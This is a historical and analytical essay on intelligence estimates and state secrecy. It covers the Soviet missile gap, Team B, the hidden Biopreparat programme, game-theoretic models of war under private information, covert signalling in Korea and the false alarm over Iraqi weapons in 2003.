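In early 1960 the analysts examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Two CIA analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, estimated from American experience that building the forecast missile force might take as many as 500,000 construction workers. They found no sign of an effort on that scale, but the U-2 had photographed only part of the country. Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months because he feared the consequences of violating Soviet airspace. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected base in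 the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

Stoertz recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that analysts had to search a great deal of territory to judge the size of the programme, which the U-2 could not do. In his 1968 paper he wrote that they had therefore not taken a lack of evidence of deployment to mean that there was none. That was reasonable, but it left them with little to go on except their expectations. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in an unpublished note of February 1961 that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt he had no choice because the missile was so important.

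The more thorough a search, the more an analyst should lower an estimate when it finds nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a programme exists before the search, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). An analyst who starts at 50 per cent should drop only to 47 per cent if *d* is 10 per cent, but to 9 per cent if *d* is 90 per cent. The analysts of 1960 needed to raise *d*, because a better argument about Soviet intentions would not settle the matter.

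### Corona and the September 1961 estimate

In August 1960 the CIA recovered the first film from Corona, a secret satellite programme. That one mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp, but sharp enough to show a launch site. By the summer of 1961, satellites had identified two missile complexes and shown that many suspected locations were either not missile sites or still in early construction.

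Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had meanwhile reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs. His reports alone were not enough to settle the dispute, but they agreed with the photographs.

The agencies issued a new estimate on 21 September 1961, and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* reproduces much of it. They estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers and would add few in the next few months. They still said they had good coverage of only a little more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. But they now knew that bases in the field closely resembled launch areas at the test ranges, so they had a much better idea of what to look for. The Air Force dissented again, putting the number of launchers in mid-1961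 at about 50.

The table compares the main forecasts with the numbers CIA analysts later established. The mid-1961 figure for the CIA's August 1960 forecast comes from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate | Whose view | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February 1960 | Most agencies | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
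| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Most agencies | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | | **4** | **91** |

The September forecast for mid-1963 was the first from the majority to include the true figure. The same estimate shows that much of the Soviet effort had gone into medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for them, most aimed at Europe, and the agencies admitted that it wanted more such weapons than they had supposed. American analysts had expected it to concentrate on missiles that could hit the United States, the ones that worried them most.

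John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap. Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because an aide had studied the failed bomber forecasts for him, but he would not reveal the U-2 evidence to prove his point. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. The following month Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more missile submarines and the capacity to build missiles faster.

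By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titans and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. General Thomas Power, the head of its bomber and missile forces, had pressed for about 10,000 Minutemen, according to the military writer Gresham. The false alarm only partly explains the build-up. Kennedy's government approved much of it after learning that the alarm was false, because it still wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack and had to settle on a number that Congress and the Air Force would accept. But McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

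### The price of Soviet weapons

Satellites made it possible to count Soviet missile launchers, but not to work out what the Soviet Union spent on them. The published Soviet defence budget was too small to pay for the forces visible in satellite images, so the CIA made its own estimate. It counted the weapons and the people, worked out what each would cost in the United States, and converted the dollars into roubles using a set of price ratios.

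In 1976 the CIA announced that the ratios it used to convert dollar costs into roubles had been badly wrong. Using new information about Soviet prices, it estimated that defence took 11 to 13 per cent of Soviet national output, instead of the 6 to 8 per cent it had estimated before. Its count of Soviet weapons hardly changed. If analysts count 1,000 tanks and learn that each costs 200,000 roubles instead of 100,000, their estimate of spending on tanks doubles, but the army still has 1,000 tanks.

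The CIA explained that most of the increase in its estimate came from prices, and that the Soviet forces were no larger or stronger than it had thought. They had cost more all along. The revision made the Soviet economy look weaker, because it meant that arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had believed. Yet many people took the doubled figure as evidence of a sudden military build-up, mistaking a corrected estimate of investment for an increase in capability.

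It was more reasonable to treat the new figure as evidence of greater resolve, since a government that spends an eighth of its output on defence appears more determined than one that spends a fifteenth. But this assumes that Soviet leaders knew how much they were spending. The state set prices, and officials guarded military accounts even from one another. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled that he was refused when he asked to see the budget in the early 1980s, though he was already a senior party official. If leaders did not know what their forces cost, the size of the burden is weaker evidence of how much they were willing to sacrifice.

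The CIA also missed a slowdown in the growth of Soviet defence spending. In 1983 it told Congress that spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, roughly half the rate it had reported before, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. The slowdown had therefore begun at about the time of the 1976 announcement, which had seemed to show that spending was growing.

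### Team B

The missile gap had made analysts wary of high forecasts, and in the 1960s their forecasts were too low. The Soviet Union built ICBMs faster than analysts expected and had more than the United States by about 1970. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whose warnings about vulnerable bombers had helped make the missile gap seem plausible, argued in 1974 that American forecasts since the early 1960s had usually been too low.

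Critics of the CIA demanded an outside review. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let three panels of outsiders use the agency's secret evidence to write competing estimates. The panels were together known as Team B. One studied air defence and another studied missile accuracy. The most influential, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims.

Pipes's panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging. It argued that Americans regarded nuclear war as unwinnable and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It thought the agency paid too much attention to weapons it could count and too little to Soviet military writing, history and ideology. The panel believed the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Its criticism of mirror-imaging had some merit, since the CIA had little direct knowledge of what Soviet leaders thought.

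The panel reasoned less well about missing evidence. It knew that the Soviet Union had done extensive research on detecting submarines by means other than sound, but nobody had found such a system in service. It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some without American intelligence noticing. The research was a reason to suspect this, but the failure to find a system was not. By the formula above, a fruitless search, however poor, can only lower the probability that a programme exists or leave it unchanged. The panel gave too little weight to the simpler possibility that the research had failed.

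Silence can be a sign of a secret programme when it replaces activity that should have continued. Flerov suspected one because papers on fission had stopped appearing. Pipes's panel had no similar drop in activity to explain.

Several of Team B's specific claims overstated Soviet strength. The panel suggested that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. It took seriously Soviet work on beam weapons, which never produced the operational weapons the panel feared. It also thought that the CIA was underrating the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but in 1985 the agency concluded that it had been overrating the accuracy of one of the most important missiles. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat who studied the declassified record, judged that nearly all of the panel's specific criticisms had been wrong and that its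 errors consistently exaggerated the threat.

Defenders reply that the panel's subject was Soviet aims, and that a few bad weapons forecasts do not settle what those aims were. They point out that the CIA had underestimated the missile build-up of the 1960s. After the Cold War, East German archives showed that Warsaw Pact exercises had assumed early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe. This supports the claim that Soviet commanders prepared seriously to fight a nuclear war, but it is much weaker evidence that their political leaders expected to win one or wanted to start one. American researchers who interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon in the early 1990s concluded that the United States had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred.

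Team B resembled the remedy Jervis recommended in one respect, since its members believed the unpopular case they were arguing. But the organisers chose them for their gloomy view of Soviet power and appointed no second panel to argue that the CIA was too alarmed, so the exercise could only push the official estimate upwards.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was meanwhile building a biological weapons programme that Western intelligence largely missed. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promised not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, signed it and then expanded its own programme.

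The Soviet military already had secret laboratories for germ weapons. In 1973 and 1974 the government added Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian enterprise making vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes did some real civilian work, and many of their staff were scientists with ordinary academic careers. Officials gave the secret research a cover story, or "legend", such as protecting crops or developing medicines. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head who moved to the United States in 1992, Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at about 40 sites.

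The cover worked because the same equipment and research can serve civilian or military purposes. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can produce a vaccine or an agent for a bomb. Research on how bacteria resist antibiotics can help doctors treat a disease or help weapons designers defeat the treatment. The convention also allowed small quantities of dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes, and it had no inspection system. Some Biopreparat factories kept spare capacity so that they could switch to weapons if war threatened, so an observer could have found one of them without finding a stockpile.

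Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too and had only pretended to give up their germ weapons. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites and concluded that there was no programme. This mistaken belief had helped to justify the Soviet programme, most of which the United States was failing to detect.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals, and drifted over a residential district. At least 66 people died. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, removed hospital records. When reports reached the West, the Soviet government blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals.

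This was a good cover story, because anthrax did occur among livestock in the region and people can catch it by eating contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory. But some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present their version in detail.

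The form of the disease could have settled the matter, since spores from a leak infect the lungs and bad meat usually infects the gut. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. Even proof of a leak, though, would have revealed only one laboratory working with anthrax and not the scale of Biopreparat.

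Much of that knowledge came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that was supposedly developing pure biological products for medicine. He defected to Britain in October 1989, during a trip to Paris. He told his interviewers that Biopreparat, a civilian organisation, was a front for weapons research, and described work on making plague resistant to antibiotics, turning microbes into fine powders and spreading them from cruise missiles. By most accounts, the programme he described was about ten times as large as Western intelligence had supposed.

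### Why satellites could count missiles but not germs

Satellites had photographed some of the sites where this work took place. Their images of military sites could show fences, bunkers and animal pens, and analysts suspected several of those sites. But a photograph of a Biopreparat roof could not show whether the people below were making vaccines or weapons. In the formula, *d* was close to zero for a programme inside civilian institutes, so years of satellite photographs without evidence of Biopreparat gave almost no reason to think it didn't exist.

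An ICBM base was harder to disguise. Early Soviet missiles were too large to move far from a railway and needed launch pads much like those at the test range. American stations could also detect signals from test flights. Once the satellites had covered enough ground, analysts could count the launchers, which had no convincing civilian use.

Germ weapons could not be counted the way bombers and missiles could. A factory can grow a large quantity of microbes from a small sample when it needs them, so the size of a stockpile is a poor guide to what a country could produce a few months later. Much of the Soviet capability lay in what scientists knew about growing, drying and altering microbes, and even a visitor inside the laboratory could not photograph that knowledge.

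This also affected how the West could check a defector's report. Satellites could test Penkovsky's claim that the missile force barely existed. To check Pasechnik's account, British and American officials needed to enter the institutes, and in January 1991 the Soviet government let them visit four. They saw chambers for testing airborne microbes and far more capacity than vaccine research seemed to require. Although their hosts said the work was defensive, the visitors left convinced that it was not.

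## 1995 to 2020: why states hide strength, when they reveal it and how secret signals are read

The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons and exaggerated its missiles. Both policies had advantages for Moscow, but they also left American officials badly mistaken about Soviet strength, and such mistakes can lead to wars that neither side wants. Between 1995 and 2020, political scientists tried to explain why rational governments take this risk.

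### Why rational states fail to settle

Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would end in. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. If they fight instead, it costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

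The room for agreement can vanish if two states disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize. A will not accept less than 0.6. If B shares A's estimate, B expects to win with probability 0.3 and will settle for anything above 0.2, which leaves a fifth of the prize to bargain over. But if B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, it will demand at least 0.5. The two demands add up to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. In general, a settlement is impossible when the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the combined cost of the war. Here the excess is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2.

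At least one of the two estimates must be wrong. The historian Geoffrey Blainey had argued that wars usually begin with such disagreements, which he blamed on national moods and patriotic fervour. Fearon asked whether they could also arise between fully rational leaders. On a strict definition of rationality, two people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so A and B must know different things. Each should then see the other's confidence as a reason to doubt its own estimate, and both would gain from comparing what they know.

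Fearon argues that they fail to do so because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve to get better terms. It may hide its strength because a rival that knew about it could prepare, and it may hide its resolve to avoid looking like the aggressor. Asking doesn't help, because B would claim to be determined whether or not it was.

Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 after a disagreement of this kind. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on the Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own largely untested army. Russia saw Japan as the weaker side and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan could not easily have corrected the mistake, because Russia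 would have dismissed a boast, and detailed proof would have helped Russia prepare for the surprise attack with which Japan opened the war.

War is possible even when both sides agree about their strength. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win, and fighting would bring A losses worth 0.1 of the prize. A does not know whether B's losses would be 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.6 of the prize, B will give way either way. If A demands 0.9, B will give way only if its losses would be 0.4. Otherwise they will fight, which is worth 0.4 to A. The larger demand therefore brings A 0.65 on average, compared with 0.6 from the smaller one, so A does better to make it and accept an even chance of war.

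In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders discounted the warning. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, so Germany missed a chance to learn Britain's position. Fearon thinks this secrecy may have kept the British foreign secretary from seeing the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

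### Arming unpredictably

Fearon assumed that states have secrets. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, asked where those secrets come from. In their models, two states begin with no private information, choose how much to invest in arms, and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the outcome depends on their arms. Meirowitz and Sartori found that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

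A much simplified example shows why a predictable level of arms would not last. State A can secretly buy a weapon for 0.05 of the prize, which raises its chance of winning a war against state B from 0.5 to 0.7. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, whoever wins. B then makes A a single offer. An unarmed A will accept 0.4, but an armed A will hold out for 0.6.

If B were certain that A had armed, it would offer 0.6, which A could accept without having bought the weapon. If B were certain that A had not armed, it would offer 0.4, and A would do better to buy the weapon, refuse the offer and fight, which would leave it with 0.55 on average. Either way, A would have a reason to do the opposite of what B expects.

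In the stable outcome, A arms half the time and B makes the low offer a quarter of the time. War breaks out when B makes the low offer to an armed A, which happens one time in eight. Defence ministries don't choose at random, but the result means that even a rival who understood A's interests perfectly could not deduce from them whether A had armed.

This depends on B being unable to see the weapon. If B could inspect A's arsenal, A would always arm, B would always offer 0.6, and there would be no war. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, notes that Meirowitz and Sartori also found a peaceful outcome when states could perfectly reveal their arms. The result also depends on the weapon's price, because A would never buy it if it cost more than 0.2, and B would know that. A rival that suspects a hidden purchase may also attack before the purchase is complete,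 a possibility that Debs and Monteiro (2013) analysed in *Known Unknowns*.

Khrushchev's missile policy resembles the case in which B is certain that A has armed. He saved money by deploying very few of his first ICBMs while Americans feared hundreds. But B in the example can only change its offer, whereas the United States could also build missiles, and it did. Meirowitz and Sartori say their theory explains why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about the military balance. The incentives to mislead that Fearon describes would also produce both patterns, so these patterns are weak evidence that states create the uncertainty on purpose.

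A government may not know its own strength until it pays to find out, for instance through secret exercises or weapons tests. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) modelled a state that can do this before its rival makes an offer. They found that war was most likely when learning was moderately expensive. If learning is very expensive, the state never learns, and the two sides can settle because they are equally ignorant. If it is moderately expensive, the rival cannot tell whether the state has learned. The rival may then make a low offer, which the state rejects because it has not learned and still thinks its chances are average. Had the state discovered that it was weak, it would have accepted the offer, so private knowledge can sometimes prevent a war.

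### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

In the example of the secret weapon, inspection prevents war because an armed A has nothing to lose by showing its arsenal. That is sometimes true in practice. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, refused to believe he was hopelessly outnumbered. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered. The Confederates lost little by showing him their guns, since he could do almost nothing with what he learned.

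Lindsey tells this story to introduce a harder case, where a state could freely prove its strength but prefers not to. Suppose a state with a secret plan would win a war with probability 0.8 if its rival did not know the plan, and 0.5 if the rival did. War again takes 0.1 from each side's payoff. If the state reveals the plan and the two sides split the savings from avoiding war equally, it gets 0.5 of the prize. If it keeps the secret and fights, it gets 0.7 on average. In this simple version of Lindsey's argument, the state prefers to fight whenever surprise adds more to its chance of winning than war takes from its payoff.

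Weak states have the same motive to keep secrets. In 1943 the Allies planned to invade Sicily and pretended to have a second army ready to attack Greece. Germany moved some forces away from Sicily in response. Lindsey concludes that overestimating an opponent can also lead to war, because a side that guards against impossible attacks is more exposed to real ones, which makes it a more tempting target. This qualifies the advice to assume the worst, which is based on the view that a false alarm mainly wastes money.

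Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long studied weapons and techniques that, unlike a new tank, may stop working once a rival understands them. If the United States can disable North Korean missiles through a flaw in their electronics, as press reports have suggested, North Korea could fix the flaw once it had identified it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares such capabilities to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which fails to deter an attack because nobody has announced it. While a capability stays secret, the rival remains "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power", as Green and Long later put it in *Conceal or Reveal*. Announcing the capability may achieve nothing without proof, which could show the rival how to defeat it.

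Green and Long (2020) thought earlier scholars had overstated the case for secrecy. They argue that in a long peacetime competition a state is more likely to reveal a capability under two conditions. One is that the state could achieve the same effect by other means, so losing the capability would matter less. The other is that the adversary may be unable to develop a countermeasure.

Two cases from the early 1980s fit these conditions well. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme would have been hard to replace and fairly easy to counter, so the United States kept it hidden. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Reagan administration released intercepted radio conversations to show that Moscow was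 lying about it. The release revealed that the United States could listen to Soviet air defence, but the Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

The United States also had to decide how much to reveal about its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, which it did very successfully in the 1960s. It kept this ability secret for fear that the Soviet navy would make its boats quieter. A spy ring told Moscow anyway, the boats became quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost ability to track them.

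American officials meanwhile said a good deal in public about their plans. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from their statements that Soviet missile submarines were targets. In 1985 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said outright that American submarines would attack them in the first five minutes of a war. The spy ring had given away so much by then that his statement did little further harm. But until 2000 the navy published no details of how it had trailed Soviet submarines.

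This supports an objection in *Article Review 145* by Holmes (2020), who teaches maritime strategy at the US Naval War College. He points out that a capability is the ability to do something, while a weapon is a means of doing it, and that a state can often advertise the ability while hiding the technical details. Green and Long had themselves made a similar point in 2017, when they recommended deception as a way round the dilemma. But advertising an ability this way works only if the rival believes the claim without seeing the details, and if the claim doesn't show the rival where to look.

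In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the risk that technology will spread. Green and Long's two conditions concern a state and its adversary, but other countries also watch what a state reveals. Learning that a weapon works can spare them years of uncertainty about whether to try building one, even if nobody shows them how.

Secrecy also has a military drawback, because soldiers cannot practise with a weapon they are not allowed to know about. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn how best to use it. Mahnken (2020) writes in *Selective Disclosure* that the gun therefore made little difference in the war against Prussia in 1870.

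### Stealth aircraft and a missile defence test

Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence research centre in Washington, treats disclosure as a way to influence what a rival buys. A state may reveal a weapon to deter an attack or to make the rival spend money on a defence against it. He suggests that before disclosing a capability, a government should ask how important the rival will think it is, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how quickly the rival can respond, how much the response will cost, and how soon the government itself could take the next step.

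The F-117 and the B-2 are American stealth aircraft, which are hard for enemy radar to detect. The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117, a small attack aircraft, in November 1988, after it had been in service for about five years. Keeping it secret until then had required extensive and expensive security. Later that month the Air Force showed the much larger B-2 bomber to invited guests, but kept them away from the back of the aircraft because the design of the engine exhausts was still secret.

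Soviet leaders already knew that the United States was working on stealth. According to Green and Long, American counterintelligence allegedly fed Soviet agents misleading details, so that Moscow would believe the technology was real without learning enough to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA saw no evidence that the Soviets had a system for countering stealth.

An article in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the two aircraft among the successful uses of disclosure against the Soviet Union, but the evidence for this is thin. The CIA's assessment dates from the year the Pentagon unveiled both aircraft, so it describes the results of the earlier period, when the United States had revealed only part of the secret. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later for many other reasons. Even if stealth worried Soviet commanders, it is hard to tell how much of the worry came from the official unveiling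 rather than from what they already knew.

Mahnken also uses the example of the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of missile defence tests. In June 1984 an American interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead above the atmosphere by colliding with it. If the interceptor had missed narrowly, the army had planned to set off an explosive in the target so that Soviet observers would think it had been hit. In 1994 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded that this plan had not affected the successful test, but that the army had made the target easier to detect by heating it. Congress was watching the same tests while deciding how much to spend on missile defence, so a deception meant for Moscow could have misled Congress too.

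These disclosures all took place in peacetime, which Mahnken thinks is the best time for them. He doubts that a new weapon would override the political motives that drive a crisis. Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, use a formal model to argue that disclosure can also make sense in a crisis. A state might reveal a weapon to replace direct military pressure, to restrain a rival willing to take great risks, or to make up for setbacks in a smaller war elsewhere. The model shows that such a disclosure could be rational, but not that a rival would understand or believe it in the few days a crisis may last.

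### Signals hidden from the public

Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Covert Communication* (2017) that a rival can learn a lot about a state's resolve from its secret acts. The rival's intelligence service may detect an operation that newspapers miss. The public does not know about the operation, so public opinion does not make it harder for the leader to back down. But the operation can still be a credible signal, because it uses up money and equipment and risks a violent response.

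Carson's later book *Secret Wars* (2018) examines one such operation at length. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jet fighters against American aircraft over North Korea. Their planes had Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots wore Chinese uniforms. They had orders not to speak Russian on the radio, but they spoke it in combat anyway, and American listening posts heard them. Stalin forbade them to fly over the sea or near the front line, where the Americans might have captured a pilot.

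American officials could learn from this that Moscow would risk its own airmen to protect bases and supply routes near the Chinese border but would not send them against American troops farther south. The restrictions were as informative as the fighting, since a government that wanted a wider war would have had little reason to impose them. Washington kept quiet about the pilots, partly because it feared that the American public would demand retaliation. Secrecy let each government fight the other without having to explain to its own people why it did not do more.

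Stalin may not have been trying to tell the Americans anything. He wanted to protect Chinese and North Korean forces without starting a war with the United States, and the disguise helped him do that whether or not anyone saw through it. The case is strong evidence that a rival can read resolve from a secret act, but weaker evidence that governments act in secret to send messages.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

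Even a signal that a rival detects may not reach or impress its decision-makers. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three periods: Britain assessing Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and the United States assessing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

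Intelligence agencies judged an adversary mainly by its military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to track. Leaders paid more attention to their personal impressions of the other side's leaders and to evidence that fitted their existing beliefs. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev more after meeting him several times, while American intelligence agencies still based their assessments largely on Soviet weapons. Members of the same government could also disagree. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet actions in Africa as part of an expansionist plan, whereas his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was exploiting local opportunities.

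Three periods are a small sample, and in all of them a Western democracy was judging a dictatorship. But the finding is a problem for theories that treat a state as a single observer. A missile base that alarms an intelligence agency may matter less to a president who has just had a friendly meeting with the other side's leader, while the agency may dismiss the meeting because it offers nothing to count.

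### Two secret interventions in Korea

China also entered the Korean War secretly, but with very different results from the Soviet air operation. On 3 October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. American officials mostly took the message for a bluff. From 19 October, Chinese soldiers crossed the border by night and hid during the day. By late November there were about 300,000 of them in Korea, several times as many as American intelligence had estimated. The American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, launched what he expected to be his final offensive, and the Chinese army drove his forces into a long retreat.

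Fearon lists the American misjudgement of China's willingness to defend North Korea among the errors that people have used to explain wars. Secrecy contributed to this error. China wanted to attack by surprise, so it hid the army that would have made Zhou's warning believable. In Lindsey's terms, surprise was worth more to China than the chance that a visible army would persuade the Americans to stop. MacArthur's expectations also contributed. American troops had fought Chinese units and taken prisoners in late October and early November, before the Chinese withdrew into the hills. But MacArthur had expected China to stay out or send only a small force, and he interpreted the evidence accordingly.

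American officials understood the Soviet air operation much better, partly because it went on for more than two years, while the Chinese army needed to stay hidden for only about five weeks. The Americans repeatedly heard Russian on the radio and had time to notice where the pilots would not go. Moscow could also let the Americans discover its pilots without losing much, because the fighters were just as effective afterwards, whereas China would have lost the advantage of surprise if its army had been discovered.

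The same difference helps explain what Moscow learned about American submarines from the spy ring. It learned that the United States could find its boats, and it made them quieter in response. But the ability to track a submarine in peacetime did not show whether an American president would order an attack on it in war. Lehman's 1985 statement addressed that question directly, though a navy secretary risked little by making it.

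## Iraq in 2003 and the theory of war over suspected investment

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after warning of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes that no longer existed, whereas in Korea it had overlooked a Chinese army already across the border. Some scholars doubt that fear of these weapons was the real motive for the invasion, but it was the Bush administration's main public argument for war. Political scientists have since asked whether a rational government could attack a rival that was not building such weapons.

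### From a missed programme to a false alarm

Outsiders had good reason to suspect Iraq. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor near Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, then built a much larger nuclear programme in secret. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. In 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm and sent inspectors with far wider powers. They discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the Americans had used in the Second World War and then dropped as wasteful. Western analysts had barely looked for it because they didn't expect anyone to choose it.

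That summer Iraq destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons in secret to avoid admitting that it had owned them. Because it also kept poor records, the inspectors could neither confirm the destruction nor account for what was missing. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and stayed away for almost four years.

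In August 2002 Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, recalled that when he was defence secretary during the Gulf War, analysts had told him Iraq was at least five years from a nuclear weapon. It had turned out, he said, to be perhaps within a year of one. After one programme had been underestimated, he did not want to rely on reassuring estimates again.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. If Iraq obtained enriched uranium or plutonium abroad, it might need less than a year. Much of their case depended on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets,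 and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his teams had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. American and British forces invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, then searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had gradually lost the ability to rebuild it.

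### Why Saddam Hussein left room for doubt

According to the Survey Group, Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once the UN lifted its sanctions. Until then he wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think he might still have dangerous weapons. In 2004 he told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in prison, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter on nuclear programmes, lists doubt as one way an unarmed state can deter its enemies, but adds that many scholars are sceptical that such methods make a state safer.

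The political scientist David Lake describes this as a problem of multiple audiences. Saddam wanted to reassure Washington while frightening Iran and any Iraqis who might rebel, particularly among the Shia majority. But he could not show the inspectors an empty arsenal without also revealing it to Iran. Most models of secrecy that political scientists have built since 1995 have a single observer, so they omit this problem.

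A deliberate bluff explains only part of what happened, because Iraq officially denied having banned weapons. In December 2002 it sent the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying so. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records, argued in 2020 that the regime had also tried to show that it had disarmed, but had handled the effort badly. Admitting the truth exposed earlier lies and could bring new demands. Leaders did not fully control their subordinates, and inspectors tended to mistake the resulting confusion for concealment.

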